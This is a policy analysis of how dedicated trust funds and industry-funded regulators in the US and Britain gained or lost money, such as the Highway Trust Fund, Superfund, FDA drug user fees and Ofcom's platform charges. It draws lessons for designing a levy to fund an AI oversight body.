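Congress created the Highway Trust Fund in 1956 to build the Interstate Highway System. Most of its income comes from federal taxes on gasoline and diesel. Lawmakers set the gasoline tax at 3 cents a gallon and have raised it four times. It has been 18.3 cents since the last increase, in 1993. The Congressional Research Service's *The Highway Trust Fund's Highway Account* (2025) estimates that inflation had reduced the tax's purchasing power by about 73 percent by 2023.

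That estimate uses a price index for government investment, and the loss is smaller when measured against general inflation. The Tax Policy Center calculates that a gasoline tax linked to inflation since 1993 would now be about 37 cents. To make up a 73 percent loss, it would have to be about 68 cents. So even if Congress had linked the tax to general inflation, it would now buy little more than half as much as in 1993. An AI levy linked to consumer prices would also lose buying power if oversight costs rose faster than those prices.

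The fund's tax base also weakened. The number of miles Americans drove grew 3.8 percent a year from 1957 to 1988, but only 1.4 percent a year from 1989 to 2022. Average fuel economy doubled between 1975 and 2023, so each mile brought in less tax, and drivers of electric cars pay no fuel tax.

The fund's highway account has spent more than it raised since fiscal 2001. Congress began covering the gap in September 2008, mostly with money from the Treasury's general fund, and the transfers since then total $275 billion, including $118 billion in 2021. About $3.7 billion of that came from a separate trust fund meant for cleaning up leaking underground fuel tanks.

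In fiscal 2025 the Highway Trust Fund collected $44.2 billion in taxes and spent $74.8 billion. The Congressional Budget Office's *Highway Trust Fund Accounts* (2026) projects that the transit account will run out in fiscal 2027 and the highway account in fiscal 2028. By 2036 the combined shortfall would reach $318 billion if the government kept paying every bill. But the law doesn't let the fund go below zero, so the Transportation Department would have to slow its payments to the states. In July 2014 the department wrote to the states to explain how it would manage a cash shortage, and about five weeks later Congress transferred nearly $11 billion to the fund.

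Congress could have raised the fuel taxes instead. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2023 that adding 15 cents a gallon to both would bring in about $250 billion over ten years, enough to close the gap it then projected for that period. In the early 2000s, a proposal for a 2-cent increase linked to inflation won little support.

A House bill in 2026 would charge owners of electric cars and plug-in hybrids a registration fee. The Eno Center for Transportation's *CBO Says House Surface Bill Needs $150B GF Transfer Through 2031* (2026) reports that the fee would raise $3.8 billion over five years, while the same bill would add $16.4 billion in spending. Congress would need to find almost $150 billion elsewhere to keep the Highway Trust Fund solvent until September 2031. The committee that wrote the fee could not direct the money into the fund because a different committee controls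 the fund's revenue.

Congress hadn't passed a long-term bill to replace the expiring highway law, so in September it extended highway and transit programs only until December 11, 2026. Without the extension, the programs would have shut down on October 1, according to the public transit association APTA's bulletin *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026). The fund, now seventy years old, depends on general revenue for much of its money and on a stopgap law for permission to spend it. The transfers from general revenue kept the roads funded, but they also made highways compete with every other federal program, which the fund was partly meant to prevent.

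### Superfund's expiry date

Superfund is the American program that cleans up abandoned factories, landfills and other sites contaminated with hazardous waste. Taxes on petroleum, chemicals and corporate income paid for most of it, but the authority to collect them expired at the end of 1995 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Because the taxes ended unless Congress renewed them, companies that wanted them gone only had to block a renewal, which is much easier than passing a repeal.

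The Superfund program used up what was left in its trust fund and came to depend mainly on transfers from the general fund, so taxpayers largely replaced the oil and chemical industries as its source of money. Congress appropriated about $1.2 billion a year from the trust fund in the years before 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Superfund Tax Legislation in the 117th Congress* (2021). Tax Notes (2021) reported that inconsistent funding slowed cleanups considerably.

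In November 2021 Congress restored the taxes on chemicals at twice their old rates, effective in July 2022. The tax on chlorine, for example, went from $2.70 to $5.40 a ton (EPA 2025). A second law brought back the petroleum tax in January 2023, according to the accounting firm KPMG. The fund's corporate income tax did not return because Congress had repealed it in 2014.

Doubling the chemical tax rates mostly made up for inflation, because consumer prices had also nearly doubled since 1995. Tax Notes put the expected revenue at $14.5 billion over ten years, or about $1.45 billion a year, which is modestly more than the earlier appropriations. The taxes are due to expire again at the end of 2031.

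The highway taxes also have an expiry date. Most of the gasoline tax will lapse after September 2028 unless Congress acts, but Congress has always extended it. This is probably because road money goes to every state, where governors and builders want it, whereas a cleanup mostly matters to the people who live near the site. An AI levy would be more like Superfund, with only a few large payers and little public support. Lawmakers often add an expiry date to win votes for a new charge, but it could be the riskiest part of an AI levy law because Congress might not renew the levy.

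### Black lung benefits and borrowed money

The Black Lung Disability Trust Fund pays benefits to coal miners disabled by lung disease when the mining company responsible can't or doesn't pay. Congress created it in 1977, with a tax on coal. According to *The Black Lung Program, the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund* (Szymendera, Sherlock and Cilluffo, 2023), lawmakers could have let the Labor Department adjust the rate as needed to cover the fund's costs, which would have been a form of cost recovery. Congress instead set fixed rates of 50 cents a ton for coal from underground mines and 25 cents for surface coal, with a limit of 2 percent of the sale price.

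These rates were too low, so Congress doubled them in 1982 and raised them again in 1986, to $1.10 and 55 cents. They have not risen since. The fund still could not cover its costs, but it could borrow from the Treasury, so miners kept getting their benefits. The loans carried interest, and the debt reached $10.4 billion by the end of fiscal 2008. Congress then forgave part of it and refinanced the rest, which cut the debt to $6.2 billion by the end of fiscal 2009.

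The higher rates were also temporary. They lapsed for all of 2019 and again for the first nine months of 2022, when the charge on underground coal fell by more than half. Congress made them permanent from October 2022. By then coal production had been declining for years, and the fund had taken on some of the obligations of bankrupt mining companies. GAO testimony published by Tax Notes put these at more than $310 million since 2014. GAO's *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2024) warned that the Labor Department still hadn't finished reforming the rules that let mining companies insure themselves, which exposes the fund to more such losses.

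With permanent rates, the tax roughly covers current costs. Szymendera and colleagues expected it to raise close to $1.2 billion between fiscal 2021 and 2025, compared with $1.1 billion in spending on benefits and administration. But the fund still owes interest on bonds from the years when the tax raised too little. For fiscal 2026, the Department of Labor requested $154.5 million for that interest, about a third more than the $116.5 million it requested for benefits.

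An AI overseer with the right to borrow could keep testing after a developer left, as long as the legislature soon adjusted the levy rate. But a loan, like a reserve, would work badly if costs grew faster than the levy every year, and the overseer would owe the money to the treasury it was trying not to depend on.

### Nuclear waste fees that the government couldn't use

The Nuclear Waste Fund had the opposite problem. Companies that ran nuclear power plants paid a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour they generated, and in return the Department of Energy was to dispose of their spent fuel. By the end of fiscal 2009 they had paid $17.1 billion, and the fund had earned another $13.8 billion in interest, according to the trade publication Power Magazine. The government had spent $7.3 billion, mostly on analysis and early design work for a repository under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. That left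 $23.6 billion unspent, and no repository had been built.

The project had powerful opponents in Nevada, but the fund's design also made the money hard to spend. Fees came in automatically, but the money could be spent only if Congress appropriated it. If the fund collected $750 million in a year and Congress released $100 million, the other $650 million counted as government income and made that year's federal deficit look that much smaller. To release it later, Congress would have had to accept a larger deficit or cut something else, and the spending had to compete with other programs for room in the yearly budget. A large balance therefore gave the program almost no advantage over one with no fund.

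The Obama administration abandoned Yucca Mountain without choosing another site, and the power companies kept paying the fee. The law required the energy secretary to check whether the fee matched the cost of disposal, but without a planned project, the secretary had no sound way to estimate that cost. State utility regulators and the nuclear industry sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington ordered a proper assessment. The department issued a new report six months later, which the plaintiffs also challenged, according to Pillsbury, the law firm that argued the industry's case.

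On November 19, 2013, the court ruled that the department couldn't charge the fee as long as it had no viable alternative to Yucca Mountain (Environmental Law Reporter, *National Ass'n of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. United States Department of Energy*, 2013). The judges called the department's method of calculation "absolutely useless" and thought it "quite unfair to force petitioners to pay fees for a hypothetical option". They ordered the secretary to propose a fee of zero until the department complied with the existing law or Congress passed a new law (order quoted in ExchangeMonitor, 2014).

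The department sent that proposal to Congress in January 2014, to take effect after 90 days unless Congress intervened. The court refused to rehear the case in March, and collection stopped in May, according to Earth Track's *Nuclear Waste Fund*. This saved the power companies about $750 million a year.

The ruling helped the people who had been paying, but it did not get the money spent. Power Magazine reported that the fund then held about $34 billion and earned about $1.3 billion a year in interest, which was more than the fee had brought in. One part of the government pays this interest to another, so it adds to the balance but brings in no outside cash. In its fiscal 2026 budget request, the Department of Energy (2025) still asked for money to manage the investments and guard the Yucca Mountain site.

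Earth Track suggests that the industry could have asked for an escrow account to hold the fees until the government made progress on disposal. An AI levy might need something similar. If a legislature collected a levy for testing and then held back the money, developers could argue in court that they were paying for a service that didn't exist. If they won, the overseer would lose its income because of the legislature's decision.

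### Land purchases and the 2020 reform

The Land and Water Conservation Fund had almost the same fault until Congress fixed it in 2020. The fund dates from 1965 and pays for parks, public land and outdoor recreation. It receives $900 million a year, nearly all of it from offshore oil and gas leases. The Congressional Research Service's *Land and Water Conservation Fund* explains that before 2020 the government could spend this money only if Congress appropriated it. Congress usually appropriated less than the full amount, and some of what it did appropriate went to other federal programs.

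The Land and Water Conservation Fund's unspent balance is now $22.3 billion, according to the legislative news service Legis1. That is almost 25 years of deposits. The balance is only a record of how much Congress could still appropriate. The Congressional Research Service's *Land and Water Conservation Fund (LWCF)* (2019) calls the fund "an accounting mechanism", and the Treasury has long since spent the cash on other things.

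The Great American Outdoors Act of 2020 turned the yearly $900 million into mandatory spending, which doesn't need a new vote each year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Great American Outdoors Act (GAOA)*. Supporters of conservation no longer have to win a vote to get the money out, because it is now available unless their opponents win a vote to stop it.

The Trump administration proposed redirecting hundreds of millions of dollars from the fund to overdue maintenance on federal land, and Congress rejected the idea for the current fiscal year. But lawmakers can make the same proposal every year, and maintaining public land is close enough to the fund's purpose to make the proposal tempting. The act also left the old balance where it was and kept the $900 million as a fixed sum, which inflation erodes as it does the highway tax. The fund would be a good model for getting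 an AI overseer's money out of the Treasury but a poor one for making its budget grow.

### Churchill and the Road Fund

Britain's Road Fund lost its money more publicly than the American funds, which lost theirs through neglect or through budget rules that few voters follow. In 1920, motorists had accepted higher licence duties under an agreement with the government that the money would go to roads. In February 1926, amid rumors of a raid on the fund, an MP reminded the House of Commons of this agreement and of ministers' pledges, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament's debates. He thought it "highly improper" to touch the fund without consulting the motorists again.

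The fund was easy to take from because it had so much money. The duties had been designed to raise about £8 million a year, but by April 1926 the Treasury expected £20.1 million for the coming year. Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, said in his budget speech that the fund held nearly £19 million in reserve (Hansard, 1926). He told the Commons that the Treasury's right to a share was "unquestionable".

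Churchill took about £7 million from the fund that year. Opponents had expected closer to £17 million, and the trade magazine Commercial Motor reported that the smaller figure made them less hostile. The loss also mattered less because the fund's revenue would keep growing. To make the budget more acceptable, he added £500,000 for rural roads to the £750,000 he had agreed the previous autumn.

The next year Churchill sought the fund's remaining reserve of £12 million. He argued that the fund's income was rising by about £3 million a year and would pay for every road scheme the government had promised, and that its coffers were "continually overflowing" (Hansard, 1927). Philip Snowden moved to limit the transfer to £3 million but lost by 234 votes to 127, according to Commercial Motor's *Road Transport Matters in Parliament* (1927). Over two budgets, Churchill took about £19 million, close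 to a full year of the fund's income.

No law prevented Churchill from taking the money, because Parliament had set up the fund by ordinary legislation and a government with a majority could change the arrangement in a budget. He assured the Commons in 1927 that he had no plans to end the fund's separate character. It kept its name until 1955, but according to a later article in Commercial Motor, its real function had ended in 1926. The article traced the practice back to the First World War, when the Treasury used the fund for its own purposes. The Treasury repaid some of that money between 1919 and 1922, but none of what Churchill took was repaid.

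Churchill had a reasonable argument. The duties were bringing in two and a half times what their designers had intended, and a country with other needs might well prefer to spend the excess elsewhere. A finance minister could make the same argument against an AI levy on a fast-growing base such as computing power. If the law used any surplus to lower the next year's rate, the minister would have less to take, and the companies would have a reason to defend the fund, because they would lose the lower rate if the minister took the surplus.

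### Fines and a cap that moves

The Crime Victims Fund gets its money from criminal fines, and a few very large corporate cases, which the government can't plan for, can make up much of a year's income. Since fiscal 2000 Congress has capped how much the fund may pay out each year, to make it a stable source of support. The fund's balance rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2007 to a peak of $13.1 billion in 2017, fell below $2 billion in the early 2020s and has since partly recovered (Office for Victims of Crime, 2025).

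The cap did a poor job of smoothing this out. It rose from $745 million in fiscal 2014 to $4.4 billion in fiscal 2018, then fell to less than $1.4 billion in 2024. Services for victims, such as shelters and legal help, depend heavily on this money, and the amount available to them fell by about 70 percent in six years. Appropriators choose the cap every year, and no spending rule binds them.

They also have a reason to set the cap low. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* notes that the limit on the fund produces a scorekeeping adjustment. Money that the cap holds back counts as a saving, which makes room for other spending in the same bill, and that bill also funds the US center.

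Congress raised the cap to $1.9 billion in the full-year stopgap law for fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's figure of $1.95 billion for 2027 is less than 3 percent higher, and less than half of the 2018 cap. In 2021, Congress had tried to restore the fund's income by adding money from settlements in which prosecutors agree not to seek a conviction, but that money is as unpredictable as the fines.

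An AI oversight body funded by fines would have the same swings in income. It would also have the most money when companies broke the most rules, although testing costs about the same when they behave well. Fines would be better used to build up a reserve than to pay salaries.

### The vaccine fund and its unspent billions

The Vaccine Injury Compensation Trust Fund pays people harmed by vaccines, and vaccine makers get strong protection from lawsuits in exchange. The fund is financed by a tax of 75 cents a dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, according to HRSA (2025), the federal agency that runs the program. The tax on a combined shot against measles, mumps and rubella is therefore $2.25. The fund has paid out more than $5 billion, according to the legislative information site PolicyRisk. Bloomberg's *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Skepticism Is Entering a New Phase* (2026) reports that it still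 held about $4 billion in February 2026.

Compensation is mandatory spending, so people with approved claims don't have to wait for a yearly vote. Under an unusual clause in the law, if the government ever spends the fund's money on a purpose the law doesn't allow, no more money can go into the fund, according to a summary of the statute by PolicyRisk. A government that diverted the money would therefore lose the fund's future income. Congress could still amend the law first, but it would have to do so openly. An AI levy could include the same clause at no cost.

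Like the gasoline tax, this tax is a fixed amount, but it has kept up with the program's costs, partly because some of the payments it funds are fixed too. The program limits payments for pain and suffering to $250,000 and pays a death benefit of the same amount. Awards for medical costs and lost wages have no cap, so costs can still rise. An AI testing body couldn't cap its specialists' pay in this way.

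The fund provides little money for staff. Unlike claims, the program's running costs need a yearly vote, and the tax code limits the fund's contribution to federal administrative costs to $9.5 million a year, about a quarter of 1 percent of a $4 billion balance. The program now has a backlog of claims, and a House bill introduced in July 2026 would have the health department estimate each year what it needs to reduce the backlog. The bill would also raise the tax to $2.20 a dose and cover more vaccines, including those against Covid-19, according to PolicyRisk. Almost all of an AI testing body's spending would be on running costs, so an AI trust fund that copied these rules could have a large balance and too few staff.

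A change in what the fund owes could also drain the balance. Bloomberg's editorial board wrote that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of the program, appeared intent on dismantling it. *VICP works. That's why trial lawyers want to destroy it*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, cited an estimate that accepting claims for conditions that vaccines don't cause, such as autism, would cost nearly $100 billion at first and about $30 billion a year afterwards. The article opposes any such expansion, and the estimate may be too high. But even a tenth of the initial cost would be more than twice the balance. The clause against improper spending wouldn't help, because the fund exists to pay compensation. An AI overseer could have a milder version of this problem if a legislature kept giving it new duties without raising its levy.

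### Causes and outcomes

| Fund | Design feature responsible | Outcome | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Trust Fund | Tax fixed in cents since 1993 | Spending above income since fiscal 2001 | $275 billion in transfers since 2008, with the tax unchanged |
| Superfund | Expiry date on its taxes | No tax income from 1996 to mid-2022, and slower cleanups | Chemical taxes back in 2022 and the petroleum tax in 2023, but the chemical taxes expire in 2031 |
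| Black Lung Disability Trust Fund | Fixed rates with expiry dates, and automatic borrowing | Debt of $10.4 billion in 2008 | Partial forgiveness, then permanent rates in 2022, with debt remaining |
| Nuclear Waste Fund | Yearly spending vote, and a surplus counted toward the deficit | About $34 billion unspent when the fee ended in 2014 | None |
| Land and Water Conservation Fund | Yearly spending vote, and a surplus counted toward the deficit | $22.3 billion never appropriated | Mandatory spending since 2020, for new deposits only |
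| Britain's Road Fund | Large reserve that an ordinary budget could take | About £19 million taken in 1926 and 1927 | None |
| Crime Victims Fund | Income from unpredictable fines, and a cap reset every year | Cap down about 70 percent between 2018 and 2024 | Settlement money added in 2021, with income still unpredictable |
| Vaccine Injury Compensation Trust Fund | Claims paid without a yearly vote, but staff costs subject to one | About $4 billion in hand and a backlog of claims | House bill introduced in July 2026 |

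## Regulators paid for by the industries they regulate

Several of the trust funds ran short because Congress set a tax and then did not adjust it. A regulator that charges its industry fees can reset them every year, so its budget should keep up with its costs better. The best documented example is drug review at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medicine can be sold in the United States.

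### How the drug fees work

In 1992 the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process*, 2026). A company can't sell a drug during the review, but its patent keeps running. Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992 to let the agency charge drug companies and spend the money on reviews. The fees were supposed to add to taxpayer funding without replacing it (Congressional Research Service, *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*). In return the FDA agreed to performance goals, and it hired nearly 600 reviewers to meet them. Today it aims to decide on a standard application within ten months of accepting it and on a priority one within six (Gaffney, *Following layoffs, the future of FDA's user fee programs*, 2025).

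In fiscal 2027 a drug company pays the FDA $4,600,753 for an application that needs clinical data and half as much for one that doesn't, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. The owner of an approved drug also pays $416,857 a year for each product, up to five products per approval. Drugs for rare diseases are exempt from the application fee, and a small company can get a waiver for its first application. In fiscal 2025 companies paid nothing for about 43 percent of applications, counted in units of a full fee.

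By law, the FDA's annual product fees are set to raise 80 percent of the total and its application fees 20 percent, which keeps the income steady. Applications fell from the equivalent of 81 full fees in fiscal 2019 to 45 in 2022, then rose to 68 by 2025. In fiscal 2024, application fees came in 25 percent below the estimate, but product fees were 6 percent above it, and the total missed its target by about 0.1 percent (FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*). An AI levy could copy this with an annual charge on every large model in use and a smaller charge on each new one.

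The agency pools the fees, so a company doesn't directly pay the people who review its drug. The company owes the same fee whether they approve or reject it.

Each summer the FDA calculates how much it needs to raise and divides that sum among the expected payers. *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (FDA, 2025) shows the calculation for that year.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Base, carried over from the year before | $1,434.4 million |
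| Inflation, 5.03 percent | $72.2 million |
| Hiring and keeping specialists | $4.0 million |
| Growth in workload | $0 |
| New positions agreed in 2022 | $4.9 million |
| Top-up of the reserve | $0 |
| Other costs agreed in 2022 | $40.6 million |
| Target | $1,556.0 million |

The FDA's inflation adjustment is better designed than anything in trust funds such as Superfund and the Highway Trust Fund. Payroll has a weight of about 63 percent and is adjusted by the growth in the FDA's own cost per employee, which averaged 5.4 percent a year. The rest is adjusted by local consumer prices. However, the formula tracks what the agency pays its staff rather than what drug companies would pay them, and for AI testers, industry pay matters more.

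The FDA adjusts its fees for workload by forecasting how many applications, trial plans and meetings it will face, then using staff time records to estimate how many people the work requires. Managers judge how many of those people the agency could hire in time and convert that number into dollars. An AI oversight body could do the same using forecasts of models and evaluations. But the FDA's adjustment has been small, at $23.9 million in fiscal 2024, $1.5 million in 2025 and nothing in 2026.

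Most of the program's growth has come from the deals that the FDA and the industry strike every five years.

| Fiscal years | Fees collected | Average growth per year since the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 to 1997 | $329 million | |
| 1998 to 2002 | $680 million | 16 percent |
| 2003 to 2007 | $1,436 million | 16 percent |
| 2008 to 2012 | $2,849 million | 15 percent |
| 2013 to 2017 | $4,102 million | 8 percent |
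| 2018 to 2022 | $5,255 million | 5 percent |

Over the whole period, that is growth of nearly 12 percent a year, including inflation. This matches the Office of Technology Assessment's average growth rate, on a budget dozens of times larger, and unlike that office, the program still exists. The growth rate also exceeds 9 percent, the low estimate of how fast AI testing costs might grow. A levy can therefore sustain such growth for about 15 years, at least when the companies paying it want what it funds.

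### A floor under taxpayers' money

The lottery studies found that legislatures withdraw ordinary money when earmarked money arrives. To prevent this, the drug-fee law lets the FDA collect and spend the fees only in years when three conditions are met. Congress has to appropriate at least as much for the agency's salaries and expenses as it did in fiscal 1997, adjusted for inflation. The agency has to spend at least as much tax money on drug reviews as it did in fiscal 1997, also adjusted. And an appropriations act has to specify the amount of the fees.

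In fiscal 2025 the FDA spent $399 million of tax money on drug reviews, against a floor of $288 million. Any shortfall would have cost it the right to collect $1.46 billion in fees. This makes it very expensive for Congress to replace tax money with fees, but it also means a careless cut could forfeit the fees. When the FDA began laying off about 3,500 people in April 2025, Gaffney warned that it could fall below its floors by accident. The margins were thinner in the programs for medical devices (16 percent) and generic drugs (17 percent). The Pink Sheet's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers* reported the same worry about a House bill for fiscal 2026, under which the agency might have had to cut other work to keep enough tax money in reviews. Gaffney suggests a grace period, which seems an obvious improvement.

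The floor on taxpayer funding didn't stop the agency from coming to depend on fees. Fees paid for about half of new drug reviews in 2008 and 77 percent in 2025, because the floor rises only with inflation while total costs rise much faster. An AI oversight body with a similar floor would come to depend on fees sooner. If its costs grew 30 percent a year, a floor that started at 60 percent of costs and rose 2 percent a year would guarantee only 18 percent of them after five years. Setting the floor by law as a fixed share of total costs would avoid this.

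The FDA still depends on annual appropriations from Congress, even though it collects fees from industry. Until Congress changed the wording of those appropriations, the agency couldn't spend fees above the amount Congress had specified, and it still can't spend $78.9 million that it collected before 2010. During a shutdown it can draw on a reserve that covers 10 to 14 weeks of spending, longer than the 43-day shutdown of 2025. But companies don't owe the new fiscal year's product fees until an appropriations act provides for them.

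### Bargaining with the payers

The fee law expires every five years, and Congress has renewed it six times. The current version ends in September 2027. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate a total sum and a list of promises, which the agency then sends to Congress. The next package is due in January 2027.

The FDA's published log of these talks, *PDUFA VIII*, lists 57 sessions with industry and three with patient groups, consumer groups and others between November 4, 2025 and January 9, 2026. In one finance session in March, industry representatives, including employees of Bayer, Vertex and Alkermes, asked for a finer breakdown of payroll and other spending, including the part that taxpayers fund (FDA (2026)). Companies may reasonably want to know what their fees pay for, but few regulators would choose to explain their payroll to the firms whose products they judge.

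At an April 2026 meeting, the agency presented consumer advocates with an agreement it had largely settled with industry. The advocates raised concerns about transparency and independent access to data. Negotiations were over by May.

Drug companies influence the terms of the fees they pay to the FDA. The agency had proposed a $10 million penalty for companies that first test a drug in humans overseas. By April the industry had negotiated a discount of about $2 million for testing in the United States instead, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). The proposal published in August would halve the application fee for applications with data from at least one early US trial. Some terms go against companies. A drug that was exempt from the fee because it treated a rare disease would owe half a fee when its owner first seeks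 approval for a common one, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's summary, *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, called the deal the first in thirty years to be shorter and cheaper than the one before it, with less hiring.

The drug-fee program could end at its expiry date, as Superfund's taxes did, but the companies that pay the fees keep asking Congress to renew it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants Congress to do so well before the deadline, and an FDA official said in November that the midterm elections were unlikely to disrupt renewal (RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*). A lapse would hurt drug companies because they can't sell a new drug until the FDA has reviewed it. A frontier developer that can release a model without approval has no such reason to defend a levy, so industry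 support for renewal probably won't carry over to AI unless the law requires a completed test before release.

### Deadlines and drug safety

GAO found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The Chamber puts the current medians at 12 months for standard reviews and 8 for priority ones. Fees can't explain the whole drop, since approval times had started falling before the fees began, but hundreds of extra reviewers must have helped.

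Critics suspected that speed came at the expense of safety. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested this in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008. They used approval times for all the drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004, as Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes. After 1992, approvals bunched up in the weeks before the deadlines. The researchers then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times:

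- The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high.
- The odds of a later "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high.
- The odds that the maker would stop selling at least one form of the drug were 3.3 times as high.

Regulators withdraw few drugs, so these estimates are imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval for withdrawals of 1.3 to 27.8. The drugs approved close to their deadlines included the painkiller Vioxx and the diabetes drug Rezulin, according to the trade newsletter item *News Briefs*.

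The FDA objected at once. Janet Woodcock, its drug evaluation director, said the agency "won't approve a drug if we're not ready" and described the deadlines as guidelines, and a spokesman said managers had permission to miss one if necessary (KFF Health News, *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*). Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, wrote to the journal to dispute the results. Carpenter's team revised its analysis, and the link between safety problems and approvals made soon before deadlines held up (KFF Health News, *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*). The figures above predate that revision and are best read as rough estimates.

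Drugs that missed the deadline caused less trouble later than drugs approved just before it, which fits the idea that some reviewers ran out of time. If the drugs approved just before the deadline did worse only because difficult drugs take longer to review, those that missed it should have done at least as badly. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found the same pile-up before deadlines and more safety problems among the drugs in it. Its evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines cut short the final stage of deliberation.

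Other evidence suggests the bargain was worthwhile. GAO found that the share of new drugs withdrawn for safety reasons rose only slightly, from about 3.1 percent of those approved in the eight years to 1992 to 3.5 percent in the eight years after. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access had saved patients well over 100,000 years of life, and that withdrawn drugs had taken away at most 56,000. These results are compatible with Carpenter's, because a program can do more good than harm overall and still make its worst mistakes in the last weeks before a deadline.

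I take this as evidence of capture in a limited sense.

The studies don't show companies buying approvals, and a tax-funded agency with the same deadlines might have made the same mistakes. But the fees did give companies a say in how long reviews could take. Until 2002, Congress also barred the FDA from spending the fees on monitoring drugs after they went on sale. Funding for faster reviews, the companies' priority, grew, while later safety checks, which served the public, had to rely on ordinary appropriations. An AI levy that paid only for tests before release would create the same imbalance. Its deadlines would also be tighter, since developers release models every few months and testers may get only weeks.

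### Reactors billed by the hour

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects American reactors. Congress sets its budget every year and requires it to recover nearly all of that money, except for some excluded activities, from the industry. Each operating reactor pays more than $5 million a year, and applicants pay for reviewers' time, at $318 an hour in fiscal 2025.

Applicants to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission complain that nobody can tell them in advance what a review will cost. A slow review costs the applicant more, and the commission recovers its costs either way, so hourly fees give it little reason to hurry. Long reviews are hardest on start-ups, which have no reactor earning money yet. In response, Congress passed a law in 2024 that cut the rate for advanced reactor developers to $148 an hour. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on new reactors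 within 18 months at most and to enforce its deadlines by capping the hourly fees it can recover. If a review ran past the cap, the commission would have to cover the extra cost itself. The FDA's drug reviewers face milder pressure, because the agency keeps its fee when it misses a review goal.

Cost recovery let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget grow when the industry expected to grow. The budget rose from about $470 million in fiscal 2000 to $1.07 billion in 2010, or more than 8 percent a year, as companies prepared many applications for new reactors. Most of the expected expansion never happened. Between 2012 and 2022 the number of operating reactors fell from 104 to 92, which would have raised each remaining reactor's bill by 13 percent if total costs had stayed the same. The industry pressed for a smaller commission, and a 2019 law capped the annual fee for reactors. By 2024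 the budget was $944 million, nearly 40 percent below its 2010 level after inflation.

In another well-documented case of leniency, the commission's staff let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio delay a shutdown for inspection in 2001. Workers later found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a thin steel lining to hold the pressure. The commission's inspector general concluded that the staff had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. The plant would have owed the same annual fee either way, so the levy doesn't explain the leniency. Regulators can come to share a company's worries just by working with it for years, and no funding design prevents that.

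### Two British regulators

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority sets its own budget each year, consults on it, and charges it to roughly 40,000 firms, mostly according to the kind and amount of business they do. Parliament doesn't vote on the budget. It grew from about £430 million in 2013-14 to about £780 million in 2025-26, an average of 5 percent a year, without any sharp rise or fall.

So many firms fund the authority that none of them can do it much harm by leaving. Until 2012, its fines reduced the bills of other firms, but now it keeps only enough to cover its enforcement costs, and the Treasury gets the rest. It therefore has no financial reason to fine firms more heavily or more often. Although Parliament doesn't control the authority's budget, ministers still influence the authority through its legal duties. A 2023 law gave it the secondary aim of supporting the industry's growth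 and competitiveness.

Ofcom, the communications regulator, is closer to the AI case because it has only a few large payers. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, it charges online platforms the cost of overseeing them, starting with 2026-27. A platform pays if its relevant worldwide revenue is at least £250 million, unless its British revenue is under £10 million. Ofcom expected the charge to be between 0.02 and 0.03 percent of that worldwide revenue, so a company with £10 billion would owe around £2.5 million. A platform couldn't avoid the charge by moving its headquarters; it would have to give up nearly all its British business. This weakens the threat to leave that made a four-company levy look fragile, although a similar European Union fee has already led to lawsuits.

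Ofcom also had to spend money for years before it could charge platforms. The National Audit Office expected this spending to reach £169 million by spring 2025. Ofcom covered it by keeping some of the fees it collects for radio spectrum, which would otherwise have gone to the Treasury, and platforms are to repay it over several years. An AI oversight body could use the same arrangement for its secure facility. The fee is too new for anyone to know how reliably it will raise money when a large platform disputes its bill or loses revenue.

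### Levies that politicians control

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal, inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Most of its money comes from a fee on the listed companies, in proportion to their market value, and a smaller part comes from brokers. The audit firms pay very little. This helps protect the board's independence, since the firms it inspects can't threaten to withhold the money, and the payers benefit from reliable audits. An AI levy could similarly charge businesses that buy AI services in bulk, though they might be harder to identify than listed companies.

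The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board is vulnerable because the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget and appoints its members. In 2025 House Republicans tried to abolish the board and hand its work to the commission, but the Senate's rules for budget bills blocked the attempt. That summer the commission pushed out the board's chair. It later approved a 2026 budget of about $362 million, 9 percent less than the year before, with large pay cuts for board members, even though listed companies could easily have afforded the old fee.

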